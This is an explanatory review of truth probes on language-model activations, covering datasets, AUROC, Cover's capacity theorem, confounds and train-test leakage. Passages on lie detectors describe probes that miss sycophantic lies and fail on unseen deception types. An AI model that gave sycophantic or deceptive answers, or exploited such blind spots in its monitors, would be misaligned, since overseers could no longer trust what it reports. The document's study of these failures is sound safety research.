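# Small and narrow datasets in training truth probes: leakage between training and test data, and generalisation across topics

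## Truth probes, their datasets and their scores

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to label the statement the model has just processed as true or false. Training the probe does not change the language model. Some researchers build truth probes to find out whether a language model has an internal marker of truth, separate from its output. Others hope to build a detector that flags false or dishonest output.

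Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the general method of probing to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties of words from word vectors. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) was an early and much-used application of the method to truth. Some later probes classified their own test statements almost perfectly but failed on another topic, or on sentences containing the word "not". The training data explain much of this gap. The usual datasets hold a few hundred or a few thousand statements, many of which follow a single sentence pattern. A probe trained on such data can learn a property that correlates with truth only in that dataset. The correlation also holds in test statements from the same list, so the test score stays high.

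### From a statement to an activation

A language model splits a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France" into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) describes each layer as adding its output to the running vector for each token. The updated vector for a token after a given layer is called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, each activation has 4,096 numbers. A sentence of ten tokens therefore yields 320 activations, and whoever builds a probe normally keeps one of them.

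Truth probes usually use the activation at a sentence's last token, most often the full stop. A model of this type processes text from left to right, so only the last activation can draw on the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also found experimental support for this choice. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending in the claim that Chicago is in Canada, followed by "This statement is:". Then they swapped in activations, one token and one layer at a time, from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Swaps at the end of the claim and its full stop were among those that pushed the model's answer towards "TRUE". They took this as a sign that the model stores a summary of the sentence there, perhaps including its truth. Another reason to use the full stop is that when they used the last word instead, the main differences between activations sometimes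 reflected the word itself. Sentences ending in "China", for example, clustered together whether true or false.

There is less agreement about which layer to probe. Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B because true and false statements were furthest apart there, relative to the spread within each class. Azaria and Mitchell tried five layers in each of two models and got their best average result from the 20th layer in one and the 16th in the other. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) compared all layers on nine tasks and found that no single layer was best for all of them.

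### Two ways to fit a linear probe

Once every statement has an activation $h$ and a label $y$ (1 for true, 0 for false), the remaining work is ordinary statistics. Most truth probes are linear: they classify by which side of a flat boundary an activation falls on. The logistic-regression probe, in the form that Poulis and colleagues use, first subtracts the average training activation $\mu$ and then computes

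$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $w$ is a vector with one weight for each number in the activation. Training adjusts $w$ step by step to reduce the loss

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \,\big],$$

which grows when the probe gives a true statement a low probability or a false one a high probability. The output exceeds 0.5 exactly when $w \cdot (h - \mu)$ is positive. The vector $w$ is the probe's direction, at right angles to the boundary.

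The mean-difference probe needs no step-by-step training. Marks and Tegmark, who call it a mass-mean probe, average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma\big(\theta \cdot (h - \mu)\big).$$

For test statements from the same source as the training data, the probe uses the score $\theta^{T} \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)$ instead of $\theta \cdot (h - \mu)$, where $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance matrix of the activations. This gives less weight to directions in which statements vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth.

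The two methods can give different directions. Suppose the activations also vary with sentence length, and the direction for length is not at right angles to the direction for truth. Logistic regression tilts $w$ to stop length from interfering with the classification. The mean difference doesn't change, because length averages out if true and false statements are equally long. Marks and Tegmark prove that the corrected mean-difference probe has the same direction as logistic regression when data is unlimited and both classes have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance.

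However, neither formula contains anything specific to truth. If the true statements in the training set are also longer on average, length no longer cancels and contributes to $\theta$ in the same way truth does. Such a feature, which correlates with the label in the training data but isn't truth, is called a confound. Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network with three hidden layers instead of a linear probe, but a more flexible classifier like this can use a confound just as readily.

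### Accuracy and AUROC

Researchers score a probe on labelled statements that they kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of these statements that the probe labels correctly, where it normally labels a statement true if it gives it a probability above 0.5. When half the statements are true, random guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5.

The other common measure ignores the cut-off and looks only at ranking. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a plot of hits against false alarms as the cut-off moves) equals the probability that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one; *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) includes a short proof. With $n_{+}$ true and $n_{-}$ false test statements, and $s$ for the probe's score,

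$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{+} n_{-}} \sum_{i\ \text{true}} \; \sum_{j\ \text{false}} \Big( \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] \Big).$$

The bold 1 equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise, so a tie counts as half. Suppose a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and two false ones 0.7 and 0.6. Its AUROC is a perfect 1 because both true statements score higher than both false ones, but its accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 is only one half because it classifies all four as true.

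Azaria and Mitchell had a similar problem when they tested their probes on 245 sentences written by the language model OPT-6.7b. The 28th-layer probe had an accuracy of 0.64 and an AUROC of 0.76, and the probes labelled about 70 per cent of the sentences as true. They then used 30 per cent of the sentences to choose a new cut-off, averaging 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 0.71. The probes' ranking of the sentences had carried over to the new text better than the cut-off had. The AUROC alone would not have shown the problem, and fixing it required labelled examples of the new text.

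An AUROC below 0.5 is also informative. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements about cities and tested them on negated versions of those statements. For probes from layers 4 to 10, AUROC fell to about 0, whereas a probe that had learned nothing relevant would score about 0.5. These probes still separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, but negation reversed the order, so the false statements scored higher.

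### Building the standard statement sets

Azaria and Mitchell wanted to train on some topics and test on another, but found no suitable existing dataset. Their True-False dataset has 6,084 sentences: 1,458 on cities, 876 on inventions, 930 on chemical elements, 1,008 on animals, 1,200 on companies and 612 on scientific facts. For every topic except scientific facts, they began with a table, such as one listing each element's name, atomic number, symbol and group. A true sentence joins a name to a value from its own row. A false sentence joins it to a different value, taken from another row chosen at random. For the scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. Two people checked the results, and Azaria and Mitchell dropped 48 facts that either checker had questioned.

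Marks and Tegmark aimed for simpler and cleaner datasets, each with one topic and one template (a fixed sentence pattern filled with different names). For the cities set, they took cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants, left out city-states and any city that shared its name with another on the list, and wrote one true and one false sentence per city. They chose the false country at random, with a probability equal to its frequency among the true sentences. Otherwise, most sentences ending in "China" would have been true, and a probe could have gained accuracy from that word alone. For the Spanish–English translation set, they gave half of the Spanish words their correct meaning and half a random one, and Marks, who speaks Spanish, removed ambiguous cases by hand. Another set compares the sizes of two numbers.

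| Dataset | Rows | A true statement | A false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-False, elements | 930 | The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1 | The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34 |
| True-False, scientific facts | 612 | The sky is often cloudy when it's going to rain | The sky is often clear when it's going to rain |
| Cities | 1,496 | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. | The city of Baghdad is in China. |
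| Spanish–English translation | 354 | The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'. | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. |
| Larger than | 1,980 | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four. | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. |

The row counts for cities and translation are those of Bürger and colleagues; Poulis and colleagues list 1,594 rows for cities.

### Small and narrow

A dataset is small if it has few rows for the number of weights the probe must fit. Poulis and colleagues, for instance, trained on 1,116 statements about cities with activations of 4,096 numbers. A dataset is narrow if it has few topics, templates, sentence forms or ways of making a statement false, however many rows it has. The 1,496 rows of the cities set come from 748 cities and one template. Marks and Tegmark made the 1,980 rows of the larger-than set by pairing each of 45 number words with every other.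 They used the numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, except those divisible by ten.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how accurately a classifier can label the statements in such sets without a language model. Garg trained simple classifiers on short runs of words and letters from the statements and tested them on individual statements held out at random. On the larger-than set, wording alone gave an accuracy of 0.99, since a sentence that opens with "ninety-eight" is true for 43 of the 44 numbers that can follow. A truth probe's score of 0.99 on the same split is therefore no evidence that it detects anything beyond wording. Accuracy was 0.65 on the translation set, with an uncertainty range of 0.52 to 0.76 because there were so few test rows. On cities it was 0.46, about chance, so the careful sampling of false countries worked as intended.

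Even the cities set has a confound, which comes from the language model's behaviour rather than the wording. The model tends to find true sentences about cities probable. Marks and Tegmark report a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text, and of 0.95 for the translation set. In the negated versions the correlations are −0.63 and −0.89, because the most probable next word after "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the sentence false. On the affirmative translation set, a probe for truth and a probe for probable text would give almost the same answers. Adding a few dozen negated translations might distinguish the two probes, but adding ten thousand more affirmative ones made in the same way would not.

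The True-False dataset is broader, with six topics and several properties per topic. It lost much of that breadth when Bürger and colleagues cut it down to consistent templates, which reduced the elements topic from 930 statements to 186 and the animals topic from 1,008 to 164. The method of making false statements is also narrow. It takes a value from a random row, which often gives an absurd result, such as the dataset's statement that a whale digs for termites with a long snout. People's real mistakes are usually closer to the truth.

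### What a test score can answer

Suppose a probe scores 0.99. What that number supports depends on where the test statements came from.

If the test statements are a random share of the training list, the score measures how well the probe works on other statements from the same list. Marks and Tegmark set aside 20 per cent at random when they tested a probe on its own dataset, and *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) still uses an 80/20 split. Even as a measure of performance on the same list, the score may be too high, because a random split can put the same person or city in both the training and test sets, which *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) classes as leakage.

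Azaria and Mitchell tested the harder question of whether a probe works on a new topic by training on all topics but one and testing on the one left out. Their average accuracy was 71 per cent for one language model and 83 per cent for the other. A probe that succeeds on this test has learned more than facts about cities, but it may still be responding to values taken from the wrong row of a table, which is how the false statements were made for five of the six topics.

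The 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote were not built from a template or table, and some were not clearly true or false. For example, the judges marked as false a claim that Lima gets an average of one hour of sunshine a day, but Azaria and Mitchell point out that this is true in winter. A probe's score on template sentences does not predict how it will treat such claims.

The same-list score is weak evidence that a language model represents truth, because truth, probable text and a close association between a city and its country all predict the label on that list. Only statements for which these give different predictions can distinguish between them. Even then, as Belinkov points out, a good score shows that a classifier can read the information out of the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

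That last doubt matters less to someone who only wants a detector, since a confound that always goes with falsehood would serve as well as truth. But the detector will have to check text from outside its training data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports scores above 0.95 for probes on Llama-3.3-70B when the test data matched the training data. However, a probe trained on one special type of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on other types of truth, so it scored false statements above true ones more often than not. Probes trained on other data also missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Training on all the types together gave high scores on each, but whoever deploys a detector has to know in advance which types to include.

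## What mathematics says about few examples and misleading features

A truth probe can fail on new statements for two reasons. First, the training sample may be too small, so that the probe's weights depend on which statements happened to be in it. Sampling error is the gap between this probe and the one that unlimited data from the same source would give. Second, the source may contain a confound, in which case even unlimited data would give a probe that responds to the confound as well as to truth. Bias is the gap between that probe and one that responds to truth alone. Adding more statements of the same kind shrinks sampling error towards zero but does not reduce bias.

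### How many labellings a flat boundary can fit

Each training statement puts one condition on a linear probe's weights: $w \cdot h$ must be positive if the statement is true and negative if it is false. There are $2^N$ ways to label $N$ statements, and almost all of them have nothing to do with truth. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of these labellings a flat boundary through the origin can fit. Researchers usually cite his article of 1965 for the result:

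$$C(N, d) = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{N-1}{k}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, which for a probe is the number of entries in the activation vector. The formula holds for any points in general position, meaning that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. In Cover and Efron's restatement, exactly $C(N,d)$ of the $2^N$ possible sign patterns for $N$ inequalities in $d$ unknowns have a solution.

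Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. Take a labelling of the first $N$ points that some boundary fits. If one of the boundaries that fit it passes through the new point, a tiny shift either way puts the new point in either class, so the old labelling gives two new ones. Otherwise it gives only one. Forcing a boundary through a particular point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings that double is $C(N, d-1)$. Hence

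$$C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d-1),$$

and the formula follows from the fact that a single point has two labellings. In a plane, for example, a line through the origin can fit all 4 labellings of two points, 6 of the 8 labellings of three points, and 8 of the 16 labellings of four.

When $N$ is at most $d$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and $C(N,d)$ equals $2^N$, so a linear probe can fit every labelling. At $N = 2d$ it can fit exactly half. In high dimensions, the share it can fit drops abruptly around $N = 2d$. With 5,120 dimensions, a linear probe can fit about 99 per cent of the labellings of 10,000 points but fewer than 1 per cent of those of 10,500. Cover therefore proposed $2d$, or two points per weight, as the natural capacity of a linear classifier.

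Truth probes are often trained on far fewer statements than that capacity. Marks and Tegmark trained some of their probes on 80 per cent of the cities set and its negations, which is about 2,400 statements. An activation in LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 numbers, so if the activations are in general position, a linear probe could fit these statements even with random labels. Subtracting the average activation first makes almost no difference, since it rules out only the two labellings that put every statement in the same class. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the activations contain anything about truth.

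The probe may still classify new statements correctly. Cover defined a new point as ambiguous if some of the boundaries that fit the training labels put it in one class and others put it in the other. When $N$ is below $d$, every new point in general position is ambiguous. For large $d$, the share of new points that are ambiguous stays close to 1 until $N$ reaches $2d$ and then falls as $d/(N-d)$. With 5,120 dimensions, the share falls to a half at 15,360 training statements and to a tenth at 56,320.

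Those numbers are for random labels, and truth labels aren't random. Cover notes that his analysis doesn't account for the possibility that points of one category may bunch together, or for the tendency of training methods to put the boundary midway between the classes. Both can help a truth probe. For example, Marks and Tegmark point out that when a flat boundary can separate the classes, logistic regression converges to the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training activation. How well that boundary works on new statements depends on how much noise got into its direction, which the count of labellings does not measure.

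### How noise gets into the direction

The mean-difference probe is easier to analyse because it only involves averages. Suppose the means of the true and false activations are a distance $D$ apart. Each activation is its class mean plus independent noise with standard deviation $s$ in each of the $d$ dimensions, so the noise is isotropic (equally large in all directions). The training set has $N/2$ statements of each class.

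Averaging $N/2$ activations leaves a noise variance of $2s^2/N$ in each dimension. Subtracting one average from the other doubles it to $4s^2/N$. This is small in any single dimension, but there are $d$ of them, so the noise in the estimated direction has a total squared length of about $4ds^2/N$. In high dimensions this noise is almost at right angles to the true direction, so the squared lengths add, and the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is about

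$$\cos\varphi \approx \frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2 + 4ds^2/N}}.$$

If the noise is also Gaussian and the cut-off lies midway between the classes, accuracy on new statements is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{D\cos\varphi}{2s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, proved a bound on the error rate that reduces to this expression for isotropic noise and classes of equal size. One of their motivating problems was classifying tumours from thousands of gene measurements on a few dozen samples, which has the same shape as a truth probe's problem.

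Take $D = 4s$ and $d = 5{,}120$. The formulas then give these values:

| Training statements | Cosine with the true direction | Accuracy on training statements | Accuracy on new statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 100% | 70.5% |
| 1,200 | 0.70 | 99.8% | 91.8% |
| 2,400 | 0.81 | 99.3% | 94.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 98.3% | 97.0% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Accuracy on the training statements falls as the data grow, because each training statement's own noise is part of the average that defines the direction. This adds about $2ds^2/N$ to the score of every true training statement and subtracts the same amount from every false one. With 100 statements that is about $102s^2$, while the real difference between the classes contributes only $8s^2$. The scores of new statements don't shift in this way. As $N$ grows, the shift shrinks to zero, and accuracy on both training and new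 statements approaches 97.7 per cent.

No amount of data can raise the accuracy above that, because the two classes overlap. *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture* (2020) studies how a penalty on large weights affects such classifiers in the same setting, where, according to its abstract, even an oracle that knows the centres of both clusters misclassifies some of the points.

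With 100 statements, the estimated direction is 74 degrees away from the true one but still much better than a random direction. Fan and Fan prove that almost every direction classifies at close to chance if the squared distance between the class means is small compared with the number of dimensions. In this example, a random direction would typically be about 51 per cent accurate. So an accuracy of 70 per cent on new statements can reflect a real signal even when the probe's direction is mostly noise.

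Noise also makes it hard to compare probes. If two researchers each train a mean-difference probe on their own 100 statements from this source, the cosine between the two directions will be about 0.07. The directions will be nearly perpendicular, although both estimate the same direction. With 10,000 statements each, the cosine would be about 0.89. Sampling error alone could therefore produce a small cosine between a probe for cities and a probe for chemical elements. Unless both samples were large, a small cosine is weak evidence that the language model represents truth differently for the two topics.

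One remedy is to drop the dimensions that carry no signal. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) gives an example with $n = 100$ and 1,000 features, of which only the first ten carry signal. With 200 features, the accumulated noise already outweighs the signal from those ten. Fan and Fan select features with a two-sample t-test, which compares the gap between the class averages on each feature with the noise in that gap. They prove that the test finds all the useful features under certain conditions, one of which is that the classes differ on only some of the features. Truth may well not meet that condition, because its direction could be spread over thousands of an activation's dimensions. Dropping most of them would then remove signal along with the noise.

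### Why real activations can need fewer statements

The table understates probe accuracy for most language models, because their activations vary more in some directions than in others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* puts the effective dimensionality of its truth data at under 100, in a space of 8,192 dimensions, and cites earlier work in which tens to hundreds were common. If the noise has size $s$ in 100 directions and is negligible in the rest, $d$ in the formula becomes 100. A mean-difference probe trained on 100 statements would then classify 96 per cent of new ones correctly, instead of 70 per cent.

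The saving depends on how large the noise is in the directions that remain. Write $\delta$ for the difference between the true class means and $\Sigma$ for the within-class covariance. The approximate accuracy becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{D^2}{2\sqrt{\delta^{T}\Sigma\,\delta + 4\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)/N}}\right).$$

The term $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$ is the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions of the noise. Because the variances are squared, one direction with ten times the usual standard deviation adds as much as 10,000 ordinary directions. Activations for statements about cities might have such a direction if, for instance, they differ strongly by continent. A small sample that happens to have more European cities among its true statements than among its false ones would then tilt the probe towards the continent direction, even if the full dataset is balanced.

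The corrected mean-difference probe reduces this problem, but the researcher has to estimate $\Sigma$ from the same statements. For LLaMA-2-13B, $\Sigma$ has about 13 million distinct entries, and Fan and Fan note that the usual estimate has no inverse when there are more dimensions than examples. According to *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009), this is why statisticians often keep only the diagonal of $\Sigma$, ignoring correlations between features. Marks and Tegmark's proof that the corrected probe and logistic regression agree assumes unlimited data, so it does not show which is better with 2,400 statements.

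A probe with no limit on its weights can memorise random labels even if nearly all the variance in the activations lies in 100 directions. General position depends on whether the activations are linearly independent, and activations that differ by only a thousandth in some direction can still be independent. The probe can multiply that difference by a thousand, and so fit the labels using directions in which the activations barely vary.

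### What regularisation does

Regularisation puts a price on large weights. The most common form, ridge regularisation, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\text{loss}(w) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The researcher sets the penalty's strength, $\lambda$. A probe needs a very large weight to use a direction in which activations vary by only a thousandth, so a penalised probe relies mainly on directions with more variation. The penalty also gives training a definite end point. Without it, if a flat boundary can separate the classes, the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so no finite weights minimise it.

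A very strong penalty turns logistic regression into the mean-difference probe. As $\lambda$ grows, all the weights shrink towards zero and the predicted probability for every statement approaches 0.5. The pull of the training data on $w$ is then proportional to

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(h_i - \mu),$$

which is the mean-difference direction, times a constant, when the classes are equally large. So the two standard methods for fitting a linear probe are two ends of a scale, with the penalty deciding where between them a given probe lies.

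*Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) cites an earlier result that, for two Gaussian classes of equal size, the optimal ridge penalty is infinitely large under both hinge and square loss, whatever the ratio of examples to dimensions. With classes of unequal size, the best penalty is finite. The result for equal classes may partly explain why simple mean-difference probes do so well on truth datasets, most of which are half true and half false. But activations are unlikely to fit the Gaussian assumption exactly.

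*Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) studies a case with strong and weak noise directions, which is closer to real activations. It compares penalties with $\lambda$ set, for each ratio of examples to dimensions, to the value that minimises the error on new data. A researcher who trains a truth probe doesn't know that value and has to estimate it from labelled statements that are in neither the final training set nor the test set. The estimate is noisy if the dataset is small, and it is only right for new data that resemble those statements.

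### A confound that more data cannot remove

Bias is easiest to see in two dimensions, where sampling error is tiny. Suppose activations have two features. The first is truth, which averages +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is a confound, such as how probable the text is, which averages +2 for true statements and −2 for false ones. Each feature has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The class means are then $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$.

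With unlimited data, both logistic regression and the mean-difference probe give a direction proportional to $(1, 2)$. This is the best possible classifier for the source, and it gives the confound twice as much weight as truth. Now move the probe to new data where truth works as before but the average of the confound is $2r$ for true statements and $-2r$ for false ones. The probe's accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1 + 4r}{\sqrt{5}}\right).$$

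At $r = 1$ the new data match the training data. At $r = 0$ the confound still varies but is unrelated to truth, and at $r = -1$ its relationship with truth is reversed.

| Test data | Accuracy of the trained probe | AUROC of the trained probe | Accuracy of a probe that uses truth alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 98.7% | 0.999 | 84.1% |
| Confound unrelated to truth | 67.3% | 0.74 | 84.1% |
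| Confound reversed | 9.0% | 0.03 | 84.1% |

None of these figures depends on the number of training statements. Even 100 statements would give a direction with a cosine of 0.998 to $(1, 2)$, and a million would only bring it closer. With more statements, a confidence interval for the accuracy on the original source would narrow around 98.7 per cent, but it would not show that accuracy falls to 9 per cent when the confound is completely reversed. A weaker reversal also ruins the probe, since accuracy is down to 50 per cent at $r = -0.25$, when the confound is reversed and a quarter as strong as in training.

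A probe that uses truth alone would do better on both kinds of changed data, but training on this source will never produce it, because ignoring the confound lowers accuracy there by almost 15 points. A researcher who picks whichever probe scores best on held-out statements from the same source would reject the truth-only probe for the same reason.

The sizes of the features are made up, and the example assumes that the features are at right angles, equally noisy and independent within each class. It also makes the generous assumption that truth keeps its full strength in the new data. Changing these assumptions changes the percentages, but the bias requires only a confound that improves predictions on the training source and whose connection with truth then changes. Text probability is such a confound when a probe trained on the cities set is tested on the negated versions, where some probes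 do give reversed scores.

Marks and Tegmark use the same kind of model to interpret the directions that separate true from false statements in different datasets. If truth has strength $a$ in both of two datasets, and a confound has strength $b$ in one and $-b$ in the other, the cosine between the two mean differences is

$$\frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2}.$$

The directions are nearly opposite if the confound dominates, at right angles if the two features are equally strong, and nearly the same if truth dominates. In LLaMA-2-13B, they found that the directions for cities and negated cities were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned in later layers. One interpretation they offer is that the model first represents something like a close association between a city and a country, and that a more abstract feature, closer to truth, becomes more prominent in later layers.

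Adding data in which the confound is reversed can remove the bias, but it may take a lot of data. Suppose a share $q$ of the training statements in each class comes from the reversed source. The mean-difference direction becomes $(1,\, 2 - 4q)$. With $q = 0.1$ it is $(1, 1.6)$, and accuracy on reversed data rises only from 9 to 12 per cent. With $q = 0.5$ the confound cancels, and the probe uses truth alone and is right 84 per cent of the time on either source. Mixing the cities statements with an equal number of negated ones works the same way. It cancels only features that reverse with equal strength between the two sets, so a confound that goes with truth in both would remain.

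Regularisation doesn't help with this kind of error. In the two-feature example, the penalised probe has the same direction, $(1, 2)$, at any strength of the penalty. If the features differ in scale, a strong penalty can create a bias that the unpenalised probe would not have. Suppose the truth feature has averages of ±0.1 and noise of 0.01, while the confound still has averages of ±2 and noise of 1. With unlimited data and no penalty, the best linear probe gives truth 500 times as much weight as the confound and is right almost 100 per cent of the time, even on reversed data. With a very strong penalty, the probe approaches the mean-difference direction, $(0.1, 2)$, which is almost entirely the confound. Its accuracy is 98 per cent on the original source and 2 per cent on reversed data. A researcher with few statements and thousands of dimensions may still need the penalty to control sampling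 error, but could not tell from the original source that it had made the probe depend on the confound.

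## How a random split distorts the test score

The calculations so far assume that test statements are independent of training statements. A random split usually breaks this assumption because the rows of a truth dataset come in groups of related statements. The same city appears in a true sentence and a false one, one fact may appear in several wordings, and dozens of rows may end with the name of the same country. A random split assigns each row separately, so most groups end up with members in both the training and test sets.

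The effect on the score depends on whether linked statements have the same label. Take the extreme case of a language model whose activations contain no information about truth. A probe can still memorise its training statements, since a linear probe with more weights than statements can fit almost any labels. If a test statement's activation is close to that of a linked training statement, the probe will usually give both the same label, which is correct only if both are true or both are false. Suppose a share $a$ of the test statements have a linked statement in training, and the probe guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

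$$a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a) \ \text{ if linked labels agree,} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a) \ \text{ if they are opposite.}$$

With $a = 0.8$, that gives 90 per cent in one case and 10 per cent in the other, although the probe has learned nothing about truth in either.

| Link | Example | Labels | Effect on a memorising probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate or paraphrase | "Paris is in France", "Paris is a French city" | Same | Score too high |
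| One fact in two templates | "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", "Fifty-four is smaller than eighty-one" | Same | Score too high |
| Shared entity | Two statements about hydrogen | Same or opposite | Too high if each entity's labels mostly agree, too low if they balance |
| Shared answer word | Two statements ending in "India" | Same or opposite | Too low if the word is equally often true and false |
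| True/false pair | "Paris is in France", "Paris is in Japan" | Opposite | Score too low |
| Negated pair | "Paris is in France", "Paris is not in France" | Opposite | Score too low |

### Linked statements with the same label

Suppose a dataset has three paraphrases of every fact, all with the same label, and a researcher splits the sentences 80/20 at random. For a given test sentence, the chance that both other paraphrases also landed in the test set is about 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. The other 96 per cent of test sentences have at least one paraphrase in training, so a probe that only memorised those facts and guessed on the rest would be about 98 per cent accurate. With five paraphrases per fact, the share of test sentences with a paraphrase in training rises to 99.8 per cent. A researcher who enlarges a small dataset by having a language model paraphrase it therefore makes this problem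 worse, even though the larger dataset looks better.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares row and grouped splits on data with repeated scenarios and wordings. One probe predicted whether a prompt had contained an instruction to deceive. With the row split, which assigns each row to training or test separately, it scored between 0.989 and 1.000. With the grouped split, which keeps all rows from one episode, and all rows with one wording of the instruction, on the same side, it scored between 0.66 and 0.95. A second analysis also trained a probe to detect the instruction, but scored it on whether the model had obeyed, using only prompts that contained the instruction. These scores ranged from 0.721 to 0.840 with the row split and from 0.365 to 0.705, a range that includes chance, with the grouped split. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because with the grouped split the probe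 must also handle a wording that was not in its training data, which is harder. Neither probe classified plain true and false statements, but many truth datasets also repeat a few wordings over many rows.

Shared entities can have a similar effect. *When the Wrong Key Wins* tests a probe on ScientistQA, where a language model has to work out from a few clues which of two people a question describes. The probe uses the model's hidden states to predict whether its answer was correct. Several questions concern the same person. On questions where Llama knew the relevant facts, the probe's AUROC was 0.904 with a random split of questions, but 0.765 when each person's questions stayed together. On the full set, the figures were 0.808 and 0.626. The paper's text gives slightly different numbers from its table (0.730 instead of 0.765, for instance). The grouped scores also come from five-fold cross-validation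 and the random ones from single held-out sets, so the split is not the only difference between them. However, a second detector, which removes influential words from the question and measures how the model's preference shifts, was tested with much the same two procedures, and its random-split scores were only 0.009 and 0.025 higher. Shared people are therefore the more likely reason for most of the probe's higher score under the random split.

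A person who appears in both the training and test data helps a probe only if the labels for that person tend to agree. This is plausible in ScientistQA, where the label depends on the model's own performance, and a model that confuses one scientist with another may do so in several questions. Shared entities will not inflate a probe's score on the chemical elements in the True-False dataset, because Azaria and Mitchell gave each true statement a false counterpart about the same element, so memorising "hydrogen" gives the probe no advantage. This holds even though a random split would leave almost every test statement with a training statement about the same element, since the 930 statements cover no more than 118 elements, or about eight statements per element.

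The same reasoning applies to the cities set, where each city has one true sentence and one false one. If a probe scores 0.99 there on a random split, memorised city names can't be the reason, because they would push the probe towards the wrong answer on a city's other sentence.

Small training sets make memorisation worse. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) measured this for an older task, predicting a word's part of speech from the internal vectors of a Czech–English translation model. The method trains a probe on half of the training sentences, then compares its accuracy on test words that occur only in that half with its accuracy on test words that occur only in the other half. For a linear probe on static vectors, which are the same wherever a word appears, the gap was 24 points with 50 training sentences and 5 points with 30,000. On vectors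 computed in context, the gap was 3 points with 50 sentences and disappeared with 30,000.

Truth probes also use vectors computed in context, so they may memorise single words less than the figures for static vectors suggest. But the comparison leaves out very frequent words, because those occur in both halves. The ScientistQA results show that a probe on a modern language model's activations can still benefit a great deal when the same people appear in both training and test data.

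### A cue that the construction plants

A dataset can also reward a probe for a shortcut that has nothing to do with particular rows. Imagine 100 chemical elements, of which 80 are solid and 20 are gases, and write one true and one false sentence about the state of each. Among the true sentences, 80 contain "solid" and 20 contain "gas". A false sentence has to give a different value from the true one, so every false sentence about a solid element contains "gas" and every false sentence about a gas contains "solid". The counts are reversed:

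| | "solid" | "gas" |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences | 80 | 20 |
| False sentences | 20 | 80 |

A classifier that labels a sentence true whenever it contains "solid" is right for 160 of the 200 sentences, or 80 per cent, without using information about any element's state.

The numbers are made up for illustration, but Azaria and Mitchell used the same rule for false statements, and their table of elements had a column for standard state. Real elements are divided even less evenly than in this example, with only eleven known gases and two liquids at room temperature. State is one of five properties in the table, so the cue would affect only some of the statements about elements.

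The cue is weaker when a property has many values and none of them dominates. Suppose 20 per cent of cities are in one country and the rest are spread thinly across many others. Under the same rule, that country appears in 20 per cent of true sentences and about 16 per cent of false ones, so a sentence naming it is true about 56 per cent of the time.

Keeping all of an element's sentences on one side of the split doesn't remove this cue. "Solid" would still appear in both training and test, and it would predict the label equally well for elements that weren't in the training data. More data can't remove this confound either, and a test score from the same list will include its contribution, however carefully the list is split. To detect it, a researcher needs either statements made in a different way or a classifier that is given only the wording.

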